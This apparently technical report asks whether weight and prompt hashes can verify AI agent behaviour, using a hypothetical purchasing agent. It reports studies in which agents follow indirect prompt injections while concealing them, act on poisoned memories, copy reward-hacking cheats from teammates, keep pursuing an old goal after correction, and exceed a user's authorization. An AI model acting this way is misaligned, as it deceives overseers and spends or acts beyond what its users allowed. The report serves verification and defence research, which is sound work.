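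The second incident concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, an update was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
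- On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

A prompt hash would have revealed the third change on the day it happened, but not the other two, which altered neither the weights nor the prompt. Even for the third, the hash could not have shown that quality had fallen. Several weeks of internal testing before release had found no decline either.

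The third incident involved a deliberate change. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable adds classifiers, small models that detect requests on risky subjects and can pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos, which is offered to a small group of approved partners, lacks some of these safeguards. On hacking tests, Mythos scores far above Opus 4.8 on some tasks, while Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8. The two products therefore differ greatly in ability despite having the same weights hash.

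In the first version of the card, Anthropic also said it would make Fable less effective on requests about building leading AI models, without telling the user (passage reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic and named three possible methods.

One was to modify the prompt. Another was a steering vector, a list of numbers *v* that the serving software adds to the model's internal state *h* while it runs:

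*h* → *h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength, and *v* might represent a trait such as caution or brevity. The remaining method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters, often called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the software uses

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has a width of 8, then *B* and *A* together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The software can apply so small an addition to one request and leave it out of the next.

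Researchers objected strongly, partly because hidden changes would make it impossible to trust tests of the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic abandoned the plan late the next day. Its apps now send such requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Its API blocks them by default and returns a reason.

| Change | Would a weights hash have shown it? | Would a prompt hash have shown it? |
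|---|---|---|
| Routing error, 2025 | No | No |
| Wrong TPU setting, 2025 | No | No |
| Compiler bug, 2025 | No | No |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | No | No |
| Lost reasoning, 2026 | No | No |
| Length limit in the system prompt, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Hidden prompt changes, planned in 2026 | No | Only if it covered the text that reached the model |
| Steering vectors, planned in 2026 | No | No |
| Added fine-tuned parameters, planned in 2026 | Only if the company merged them into the weights file | No |

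Only one of the nine changes in the table would certainly have broken a match of both hashes, so the table is a reason not to treat such a match as evidence that nothing important has changed. But all nine happened at one company, and they are not a fair sample of what goes wrong with AI services. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, changed the weights.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of AI, points out in *Notes on Inference Integrity* that a company could aim a hidden change at a political party or a single person. Tests by anyone else would then find nothing. Even the Fable plan would have been hard to detect from outside. If 0.03% of requests trigger a change, 1,000 ordinary test prompts have only a 26% chance of including at least one such request. Forethought wants companies to promise not to make such changes, and to publish standards for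 the whole system, not just the model. It considers such promises weak protection and expects outside verification to follow.

### Hashing the settings and software too

Settings, programs and adapters can also be hashed, and some of the systems described earlier already measure part of this. A hash of the settings would have revealed the wrong TPU setting and the lower default effort, provided that the reference value came from a correct configuration. A hash of the agent's program would have changed with the update that lost the agent's reasoning. Hashing more of the configuration therefore helps, but it works better for some parts than for others.

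Sampling settings are the easiest part because they are short enough for the server to sign the values themselves instead of a hash. The laboratory's software could then accept any temperature up to 1, whereas with a hash it would have to approve every acceptable combination separately. But a settings file may contain only defaults, and many services let the caller, here the purchasing agent's scaffold, choose a temperature for each request. Either the signature on each answer would have to cover the settings used for that answer, or the serving program would have to refuse any settings other than the signed ones.

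In the worked example, the agent complies about once in 56 attempts at temperature 1. An operator that chooses the random seed can therefore keep trying seeds until the agent places the order, then present that answer as an ordinary output of the approved model and settings. The laboratory should supply the seed, or at least make the operator commit to one before seeing the request.

Ruling out adapters and steering vectors is harder than identifying them. An attestation could list the hash of every weights file the server has loaded, but a program that accepts new adapters while it runs can load another after the attestation is made. The reviewer would have to check that the approved program either cannot load adapters or records each one it uses. The same check is needed for steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal state. The reviewer would also have to check that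 the program keeps the weights at the precision in which it loaded them, since some software can round them afterwards.

A hash of the serving code identifies which code the server runs, but not whether that code has bugs. If the reviewer had approved the faulty build that served Claude Haiku 3.5, every check would have passed even while the model picked the wrong tokens. The routing error is a different problem, because each server might pass its own check. The laboratory would need to know which server answered its request and whether that server had the right configuration for it.

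The number of reference values also grows quickly. According to InfoQ, Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each type needs its own optimizations. The company would need at least three sets of values, and new ones with each update. Haldar and colleagues described the same problem with software patches in 2004.

Some of what affects an answer, such as how busy the server is, isn't stored in any file, so nobody can hash and approve it in advance. Batch-invariant routines solve much of this problem because they remove the effect of batch size, which varies with server load, and leave only a setting to check. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* explains that operators of the vLLM serving program turn these routines on with an environment variable, a value that the operating system passes to the program when it starts. A hash of the program's files would not show whether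 the routines were on, so the attestation must include that value too. The feature is still in beta and may slow the server down.

Other differences between services have even less to do with the hashed files. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted versions of open models in the last quarter of 2025. They define a service by its model, provider, protocol, usable context length, price, speed, reliability and the time of measurement. An attestation could cover the protocol and the context limit, but not whether the server will be slow or unavailable tomorrow. If a request times out halfway through an order for gloves, the purchasing agent may try again and order them twice, even if the model is identical in both attempts.

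A complete hash of the settings and software would still let the laboratory check whether the reviewer and the operator used the same ones, and it would reveal most of the changes in the table. But the agent's memory, tools and inputs could differ even if the hashes matched.

### An experiment that would measure the variation

None of these studies measures how much an agent's actions vary when both hashes match. Howard, Larsen and Kadadekar mainly tested short refusals by models with at most 27 billion parameters. The actions of an agent that spends money over a dozen turns could vary more, because an early difference can grow, or less, because the agent has several chances to correct itself. Anthropic's remark that Claude often recovers from mistakes suggests the second is a real possibility.

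An experiment with the purchasing agent could settle this. Researchers would keep the weights, prompt, scaffold, starting memory and tools the same, and replace the suppliers with a simulation that always gives the same reply to the same query. They would then vary the temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, batching, serving program and type of chip. For each order, they would record whether the agent asked for consent, which supplier it chose and how much it spent, ignoring differences in wording.

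They would first need to repeat the test many times without changing anything, to find out how much the agent varies by chance. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of missing consent from a 2% rate, they would need about 2,300 orders at each combination of settings. Four temperatures, two values of top-p and two kinds of batching make 16 combinations, or about 37,000 simulated orders. An operator who commits to one configuration would need far fewer, because they could follow Kadadekar's advice and test only the exact software and batch setting that customers will use.

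If the rate of missing consent stayed between 1% and 1.5% across every reasonable combination, the laboratory could safely rely more on the two hashes and worry less about settings. If it ranged from 1% to 20%, a hash match without the settings would be little help in predicting whether the agent will ask for consent. Either result would apply only to this agent and to changes that an honest operator might make. A dishonest operator could train an adapter to stop the agent from asking, and the laboratory could not learn how well that would work by testing ordinary settings.

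## Same hashes, different memory, tools and inputs

Even if the operator never changes the settings or code, the purchasing agent reads new text on every turn, and the reviewer has seen almost none of it.

### The template and the full context

The agent's system prompt is a template with blanks for the date, the laboratory's name and the remaining budget. The scaffold fills in the blanks before it calls the model. Because the filled-in text includes the date, its hash changes at midnight, so an operator who wants a lasting reference value has to publish the template's hash.

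The filled-in template is only the start of what the model receives. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, write an agent's input as four texts joined end to end. In the letters used earlier, that is

context = [P ‖ M ‖ T ‖ x]

where P is the system prompt, M the stored memories, T the descriptions of the tools and x the request. In a longer task, the scaffold also adds the agent's earlier turns and the results of its tool calls.

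| Part of the context | In the purchasing agent | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Approved suppliers only, consent above $5,000 | Operator | When the operator edits it |
| Filled-in details | Date, laboratory's name, remaining budget | Scaffold | Daily, or with each order |
| Tool descriptions | What the catalog search does and which options it takes | Operator or the tool's maker | With each update of the tool |
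| Stored memories | Notes on suppliers and past orders | The agent, or a program that summarizes its sessions | After each session |
| Tool results | Quotes, catalog pages, messages | Suppliers and other outsiders | Every turn |
| Earlier turns | The agent's own reasoning and tool calls | The agent | Every turn |

A matching prompt hash covers only the first row. The other rows can change without the operator doing anything. For example, if the company that runs the catalog search starts listing sponsored suppliers first, the same query will return a different page to the agent.

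### Two copies that choose different suppliers

Two laboratories use the purchasing agent, and the operator runs a separate copy for each. The copies have the same weights, prompt template, scaffold, settings and serving software, and every hash matches. Both run at temperature 0 with batch-invariant routines, so the same context always gives the same answer. On Wednesday, each laboratory asks for forty boxes of gloves by Friday. Both copies receive the same quotes from the same two approved suppliers, $11.20 a box from Northgate and $12.10 from Hollis.

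The first copy's memory contains the note "Northgate delivered four days late in March," and it orders from Hollis for $484. The second copy's memory contains a note that the staff liked Northgate's gloves, and it orders from Northgate for $448. Neither choice is a mistake, since operators give agents a memory to let them learn from events such as late deliveries.

But a false note enters the context the same way as a true one. A third copy might hold the note "The director has approved all Northgate orders in advance" and place an $8,000 order without asking. Whether the order is acceptable depends on what the director actually said.

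An agent can also misapply notes that are true and harmless. Dabas and colleagues gave eight models 105 invented professional tasks, each with a tool call whose options affected performance, safety, security or legal compliance. They tested the models with no memories, with neutral memories of the user's private life, and with private memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. None of the memories was relevant to the task. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of these options moved to a worse value with neutral memories, and 38% to 83% did with memories that revealed a trait.

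These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues had a program revise each scenario over several rounds to make the effect as large as possible. When they replaced the memories with ones written for a different scenario about the same trait, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. So a note that the laboratory's manager always flies economy might well push the purchasing agent toward a cheaper grade of chemical.

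### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Suppliers write much of the purchasing agent's context, and one could slip in text that the model takes for an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, a model was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, and the attacker wrote part of what it read next. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the model take a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

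The attackers had unusual advantages because they could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Concealment still matters to the laboratory because a successful attack could end with a normal order confirmation.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports, from Anthropic's system card, that every attack on Claude Opus 5 failed across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. On the same test, the success rates were 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, two models that have the same weights as each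 other. A weights hash is useful evidence because it shows whether the agent runs a model that resists injection well or badly.

However, resistance to attacks also depends on where the model works. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards outside the model lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.5, improved safeguards cut successful attacks from 8.0% to 1.4%. Moving the purchasing agent from a catalog search tool to an ordinary web browser, or switching off a filter, could change its resistance more than a new model would, without changing the weights hash.

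### Planted memories

An agent tricked by an instruction in a supplier's message may get one order wrong, but if it has a memory, it may store the instruction and follow it for months.

Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found that 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, had used about 50 prompts to try to plant favorable notes about themselves in the memories of AI assistants. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI." Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in to request a summary and have the assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts worked, but says the success of such prompts varied between assistants and over time.

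Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, did measure success, on six models current in spring 2026. They hid instructions in documents ranging from news articles to code, using 700 combinations of document and attack goal. Some goals concerned the user's supposed preferences and beliefs, such as a favorite brand, and others concerned actions, such as where to send exported files. The researchers then started new conversations without the document.

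| Stage | Preferences and beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the planted memory, using its own memory tool | 64% to 99.8% | 6.5% to 97% |
| The memory software retrieves it for a related request | 90% to 95% | 94% to 98% |
| The assistant acts on it after retrieval | 42% to 85% | 60% to 89% |
| The whole attack succeeds, related request | 41% to 74% | 3% to 66% |
| The whole attack succeeds, unrelated request | 0% to 1% | 0% to 5% |

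Each range runs from the most to the least resistant model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to plant a memory in, but it followed planted memories about actions in 60% of related tasks once they were in its context. An optimized warning in the system prompt reduced the rate at which false preferences were planted from 99.4% to zero for GPT-5.4 and from 95% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attackers adapted to the warning, Kimi's rate rose to 64.6%. Using a prompt hash to confirm that such a warning is present therefore gives some information about the risk, but how much depends on the model.

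High reported success rates for memory attacks warrant some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack, with a reported success rate above 95% for planting entries in memory, had been tested mostly under idealized conditions.

Memory software also affects an agent's behavior. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They added one malicious instruction to one tool result and tracked it through later sessions. In the basic test, the agent carried out the instruction in at least one later session in 15% of runs with the Mem0 system and 46% of runs with A-MEM. All five systems sometimes made new entries that contained the instruction, so deleting the original entry would not always have removed it.

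### Drift over long sessions

An agent can also drift from its instructions without being attacked. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt influences the model less as the rest of the context grows.

In 2025, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* found that every agent it tested drifted to some degree during long tasks under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation, in which an agent trades stocks for profit while messages press it to favor companies with low emissions. This time, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued the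 drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt with the opposite one after 15 steps and left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. If the purchasing agent's operator corrected a faulty prompt in the middle of a session, the new hash would match the reviewer's, but the agent might keep behaving as it had under the old prompt. *Layered Mutability* (2026) similarly reports that restoring an agent's original prompt did not restore its original answers while 50 memories from the altered period remained. This evidence is weaker because the study compared the meaning of answers, which almost any change in context can shift.

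Drift can be sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These collapses were not clearly related to how full the context was. Drift also has causes other than chance in sampling. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that overstep what a user has authorized. In the three models that did so most, a task that went wrong in one run went wrong in about 83% to 86% of runs.

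### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents are another source of text. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Most of the problems included one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test and required an agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

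Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the tests had accepted or rejected it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The weights never changed, but the record accounts for only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The teams' instructions also included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents without the sentence. Adding such a sentence to the system prompt would change the prompt hash, but the hash would not show the effect of the record. The record alone had a large effect in a separate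 experiment, where cheating rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, and 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

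Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a hash confirming that the agent ran on this model would have been very informative in this setting. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, and the ranking of models may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, which are quite different from buying gloves. The closest equivalent in purchasing would be a shared order log showing that another agent had split an $8,000 order in two to avoid asking for consent, and that the payment had gone through.

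### Hashing and logging a changing state

Someone who relies on hashes can reply that memory and inputs are also just bytes. The scaffold could record everything the agent reads and does, and link the entries so that nobody can quietly alter one:

Lₜ = h(Lₜ₋₁ ‖ Mₜ ‖ cₜ ‖ aₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory at turn *t*, cₜ is the full context and aₜ is the action. Each value of L includes the one before it, so changing any entry changes every later value.

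*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes a record of this kind that also includes who authorized each action. A log alone is a self-report, because the operator's own software writes it. In this proposal, a security chip therefore signs the hash of each outcome together with a fresh nonce and measurements of the machine, including the model. In a small trial on an emulated chip, the checks detected a simulated model swap, a replayed signature and a forged outcome.

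After a bad order, the laboratory could use such a log to find the supplier's message that came just before it and the session in which a false note entered the memory. Someone has to keep the text as well as the hashes, because a lost message can't be recovered from its hash. Sokolov adds that when a model samples its output, a single rerun may not produce the same action. Investigators could instead replay the recorded context many times, with and without the suspicious message, and compare how often the agent places the order.

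None of this approves the memory in advance. Yang and colleagues describe memory with the rule

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where *t* now counts sessions, τₜ is everything that happened in the latest session and U is the software that updates the memory. A reviewer can approve the starting memory M₀, which may be empty, and the code of U. But τₜ includes next week's quotes and the agent's own sampled words, so nobody can compute a reference value for Mₜ before they exist. Even if each session could add only one of ten possible notes, there would be 10^30 possible histories after thirty sessions. Otsuka and colleagues make a related distinction when they list a model's identity as stable until retraining, and an agent's as lasting for a session or a task.

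A reviewer could read and approve each new version of the memory. The safety would then come from the review, and the hash would only record which version the reviewer had read. Reading entries one at a time would not be enough, because an entry's effect depends on the rest of the memory. When Yang and colleagues tested a memory system called Letta, the agent followed the planted instruction in about 15% of later tasks if the memory started empty, but in none if it started with about 50 ordinary conversations.

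*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a looser comparison. A program converts the current memory and a trusted ledger of facts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how far apart they are. This could catch gradual distortion from summarizing summaries. It would probably miss a consent limit changing from $5,000 to $50,000, because the measured distance between the two sentences would be small.

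The agents should also not be able to see the log. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through the shared record, even when the record correctly showed the cheat as rejected.

### Restricting memory and actions

The simplest alternative is to have no persistent memory. M is then empty at the start of every order, a state that a reviewer can approve and a scaffold can enforce. Vaid has some evidence that a fresh start helps. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But the purchasing agent would forget late deliveries, and a message it read during the current order could still mislead it.

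A less drastic option is to let only approved sources write to the memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defenses and found that planted memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses. Memories that came through tool results or other agents did more damage than those that came through the user. The purchasing agent could store only what the laboratory's staff enter and what the delivery records confirm. This would not stop the misapplied preferences that Dabas and colleagues studied, which came from the user. It might not stop the buttons that Microsoft found, because a pre-filled request looks as if the user had typed it. An operator could go further and give the agent a fixed file of notes that the reviewer has read, which would have a reference value only because it would then be a second system prompt.

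The third option is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it has read. The payment program described earlier does this, and so does Microsoft's FIDES. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as a deterministic defense against prompt injection. FIDES uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what untrusted data can influence.

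A limit of this kind is the best of the three for the consent rule. Unlike the memory, the program does not change from turn to turn, so it has a reference value. The limit does not control choices within it, however. An agent could place twenty orders of $4,900, for a total of $98,000, without asking for consent, so the program would also need a monthly cap.

### Testing whether memory matters

If the operator keeps the memory, the laboratory will want evidence that its contents don't affect the behavior it cares about. For consent, the claim would be that

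|Pr(no consent | M) − Pr(no consent | M′)| ≤ ε

for any two memories M and M′ that the agent could plausibly hold, where ε is a difference small enough to ignore and everything else stays fixed. The laboratory wouldn't want the same to be true of the choice of supplier, which ought to depend on memory.

Dabas and colleagues' three conditions are a good basis for the test, so researchers would run the same orders with an empty memory, with neutral notes, and with notes that favor speed or thrift. They would add memories copied from live agents after months of use and memories planted by attackers. If the agent always asked for consent in 3,000 orders with one kind of memory, researchers could be 95% confident that its true failure rate with that kind of memory was below about 0.1%. Testing all five kinds would take 15,000 simulated orders. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's 84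 cases, but by the same calculation, that rules out only cheating rates above about 3.5%.

Swapping the memories of the two live copies would be a useful further check. If the first laboratory's copy then started skipping consent and the second laboratory's copy stopped, the cause would be the memory, not some unnoticed difference between the machines.

The planted memories should come from attackers who can adapt to the agent. When Yang and colleagues used a language model to refine their malicious instruction for each memory system, the share of affected runs rose from 15% to 40% with Mem0 and from 17% to 51% with Letta. These had been the most resistant of the five systems, but after the refinement Graphiti was the most resistant, with 30% of runs affected.

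## Different hashes for re-sharded, converted and quantized copies

A hash mismatch doesn't always mean that an agent behaves differently. If the purchasing agent's operator split the approved model into more files so that it loaded faster, the laboratory's software would reject the agent even though it acts just as the reviewer's copy did. The software would also reject a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which might behave differently.

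| What the operator does | File hashes | Values of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the model into more files | Change | Same |
| Reorders the weights within a file | Change | Same |
| Edits a description stored in the file | Change | Same |
| Converts 16-bit numbers to 32-bit | Change | Same |
| Converts 32-bit numbers to 16-bit | Change | Usually rounded slightly |
| Quantizes to 8 or 4 bits | Change | Rounded more |
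| Trains the model further | Change | Different |

A file hash can't distinguish between these cases. Other checks can distinguish some of them, but they can't measure how much the rounding affects what the agent does.

### One model in one file or two

A model's weights are stored in named blocks called tensors, usually matrices or lists of numbers. Many developers publish them in the safetensors format. According to its documentation on docs.rs, a safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. The header can also hold free-form notes and end in padding spaces, and the raw weights follow it. Adding one more space changes the file's hash but none of the weights.

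A tiny model might have two tensors of 16-bit numbers. Tensor *a* has two rows and three columns and takes up 12 bytes. Tensor *b* is a list of three numbers and takes up 6 bytes. If the operator saves both in one file, the header lists *a* at bytes 0 to 12 and *b* at bytes 12 to 18. If the operator saves them in two files, *b* has its own header, which lists it at bytes 0 to 6. The laboratory gets one hash from the first version and two from the second, and all three differ even though the 18 bytes of weights are the same.

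Hashing each tensor separately solves this. For each tensor, the verifier computes

*t* = h(name ‖ number format ‖ shape ‖ weights)

and then combines the results in alphabetical order of the names:

H = h(*t*ₐ ‖ *t*_b)

Both versions of the model now have the same H because the calculation leaves out file boundaries, positions and notes. If H doesn't match, the verifier can compare the separate values of *t* to find which tensor changed.

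Some software already works this way. llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, includes a tool for this called *llama-gguf-hash*.

The tool hashes each tensor as well as the whole model. According to its notes, an ordinary file hash is unsuitable when someone has updated only the metadata. *Sentry* (2025) describes a way to hash the tensors on the graphics chip after the model has loaded, so the layout of the files on disk doesn't affect the hash. Sigstore's *model_signing*, a software library for signing published models, is designed to allow tensor hashes but currently supports only files and parts of files. NVIDIA's published manifests also list files, so a customer who re-shards a signed model can no longer check it against the signature.

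### What a tensor hash must include

If a scheme leaves out names, shapes or number formats, different models can have the same hash. The 12 bytes of tensor *a* could be two rows of three numbers or three rows of two, which give different results when multiplied by an input. The bits 0011110000000000 stand for 1 in FP16 and about 0.0078 in BF16, both common 16-bit formats.

The whole-model hash in llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp* covers only the raw weights, in the order the file lists them. Someone could swap the names of two tensors of the same size, so that the model used each in the other's place, without changing this hash, yet harmlessly reordering the tensors would change it. The tool also hashes each tensor separately and lists the result beside the tensor's name, which would expose the swap. Neither kind of hash covers shape or number format. These gaps matter little to a developer looking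 for accidental damage, but a laboratory that distrusts the operator needs a stricter scheme.

The scheme must also mark where each part ends, or a tensor named "w1" with shape "23" could produce the same hash input as one named "w12" with shape "3." *H-CRSPV* (2026), a design for verifying model releases, fixes the width, byte order and length of the numbers. It also rejects duplicate names, because a file could otherwise contain two tensors called *b*, and the verifier might hash one while the serving software loaded the other.

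*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard, defines a model's hash as the hash of all its tensors "in canonical order" but doesn't define the order. Two companies could follow the proposal and still compute different hashes for the same model. The draft expired in October 2026.

A tensor hash covers only the weights, but other data in a model file can also affect behavior. Files in llama.cpp's GGUF format, for example, can include the tokenizer and the chat template. The laboratory would need to hash these separately, since an outdated template can change a model's answers. This probably happened at two of the hosts that Karvonen and colleagues tested.

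### Conversions between number formats

Converting a BF16 number to the standard 32-bit format adds 16 zero bits to the end and leaves the value unchanged. The tensor hash still changes because the format and the bytes are different. A verifier can avoid this mismatch by converting both copies to 32 bits before hashing them, with a rule for special cases such as zero, which has a positive and a negative form.

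Converting 32-bit weights to BF16 usually rounds them, but if they originally came from a BF16 file, converting them back recovers that file's values exactly. Converting BF16 to FP16 preserves most values, but numbers closer to zero than about 0.000008 can lose digits, and numbers above 65,504 don't fit. Knowing which conversion was used therefore isn't enough to tell whether it was exact for this model, so the verifier has to compare the values.

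Converters may also rename tensors or rearrange the rows of a matrix to suit the new software. The verifier then needs a published list of these changes to undo them before hashing.

### How rounding can change an answer

Quantization to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight. The software usually divides the weights into small groups and chooses a step size for each group. For example, if a group contains the weights 0.12, −0.53 and 0.98 and the step is 0.14, the software rounds them to the nearest multiples of 0.14, which are 0.14, −0.56 and 0.98, and stores these as the whole numbers 1, −4 and 7.

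Now suppose these weights produce the score of the token that starts a request for consent, and the input is (1, 1, 0.5):

Original: 0.12 × 1 − 0.53 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.08

4-bit copy: 0.14 × 1 − 0.56 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.07

Suppose also that another token, which starts an order without consent, scores 0.075 in both versions. At temperature 0, the original asks for consent, but the copy places the order.

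The change has this effect only because the scores were nearly tied. If the competing token's score were 0.02, both versions would ask for consent. With sampling at temperature 1 and only these two tokens to choose from, the probability of ordering without consent would rise only from 49.9% to 50.1%. But in a real model, billions of small errors pass through many layers, where they can cancel out or add up, and we can't tell which will happen from the size of the rounding step.

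Different quantization methods also produce different errors from the same weights. The example uses rounding to nearest, the simplest method. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose rounded values that should change the model's output less. GGUF formats have names such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, where the first number is roughly the bits per weight.

### Refusals after quantization

*Q-resafe* (2025) reported that every quantization method it tested made models less safe, and that quantizing to fewer bits reduced safety more. Results from 2026 are more mixed.

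*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge.

| Format | Approximate bits | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
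| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

The quantization method mattered more than the number of bits, since Q4_K_M changed refusals far less than AWQ or GPTQ did. Answer quality was also a poor guide to safety. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, a separate measure of refusals fell by 12 to 68 points while quality stayed about the same or improved. The worst was a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 8.5 points higher than the original on a standard measure of quality, so a company that tested only quality would probably have approved it.

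*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of medical exam questions better than any other model at 4 bits, but had the largest drop in refusals of harmful medical requests.

A 4-bit copy can also refuse more often than the original. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. At full precision, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them. Its quantized copies differed as follows:

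| Copy of Llama-3.2-3B | Bits per weight | Change in share of prompts it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | −1.3 points, not significant |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | +2.5 points, not significant |
| Rounding to nearest | 4.50 | −10.3 points |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +1.0 point, not significant |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | −5.2 points |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 points |

The copy made by rounding to nearest also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't simply safer. Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction, refusing 8.6 points fewer.

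Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of a Llama model refused 22.7 points less often, but Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ copy of the same model. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Kaya also suggests that separately made copies have different rounding errors, so audits of the same model can disagree.

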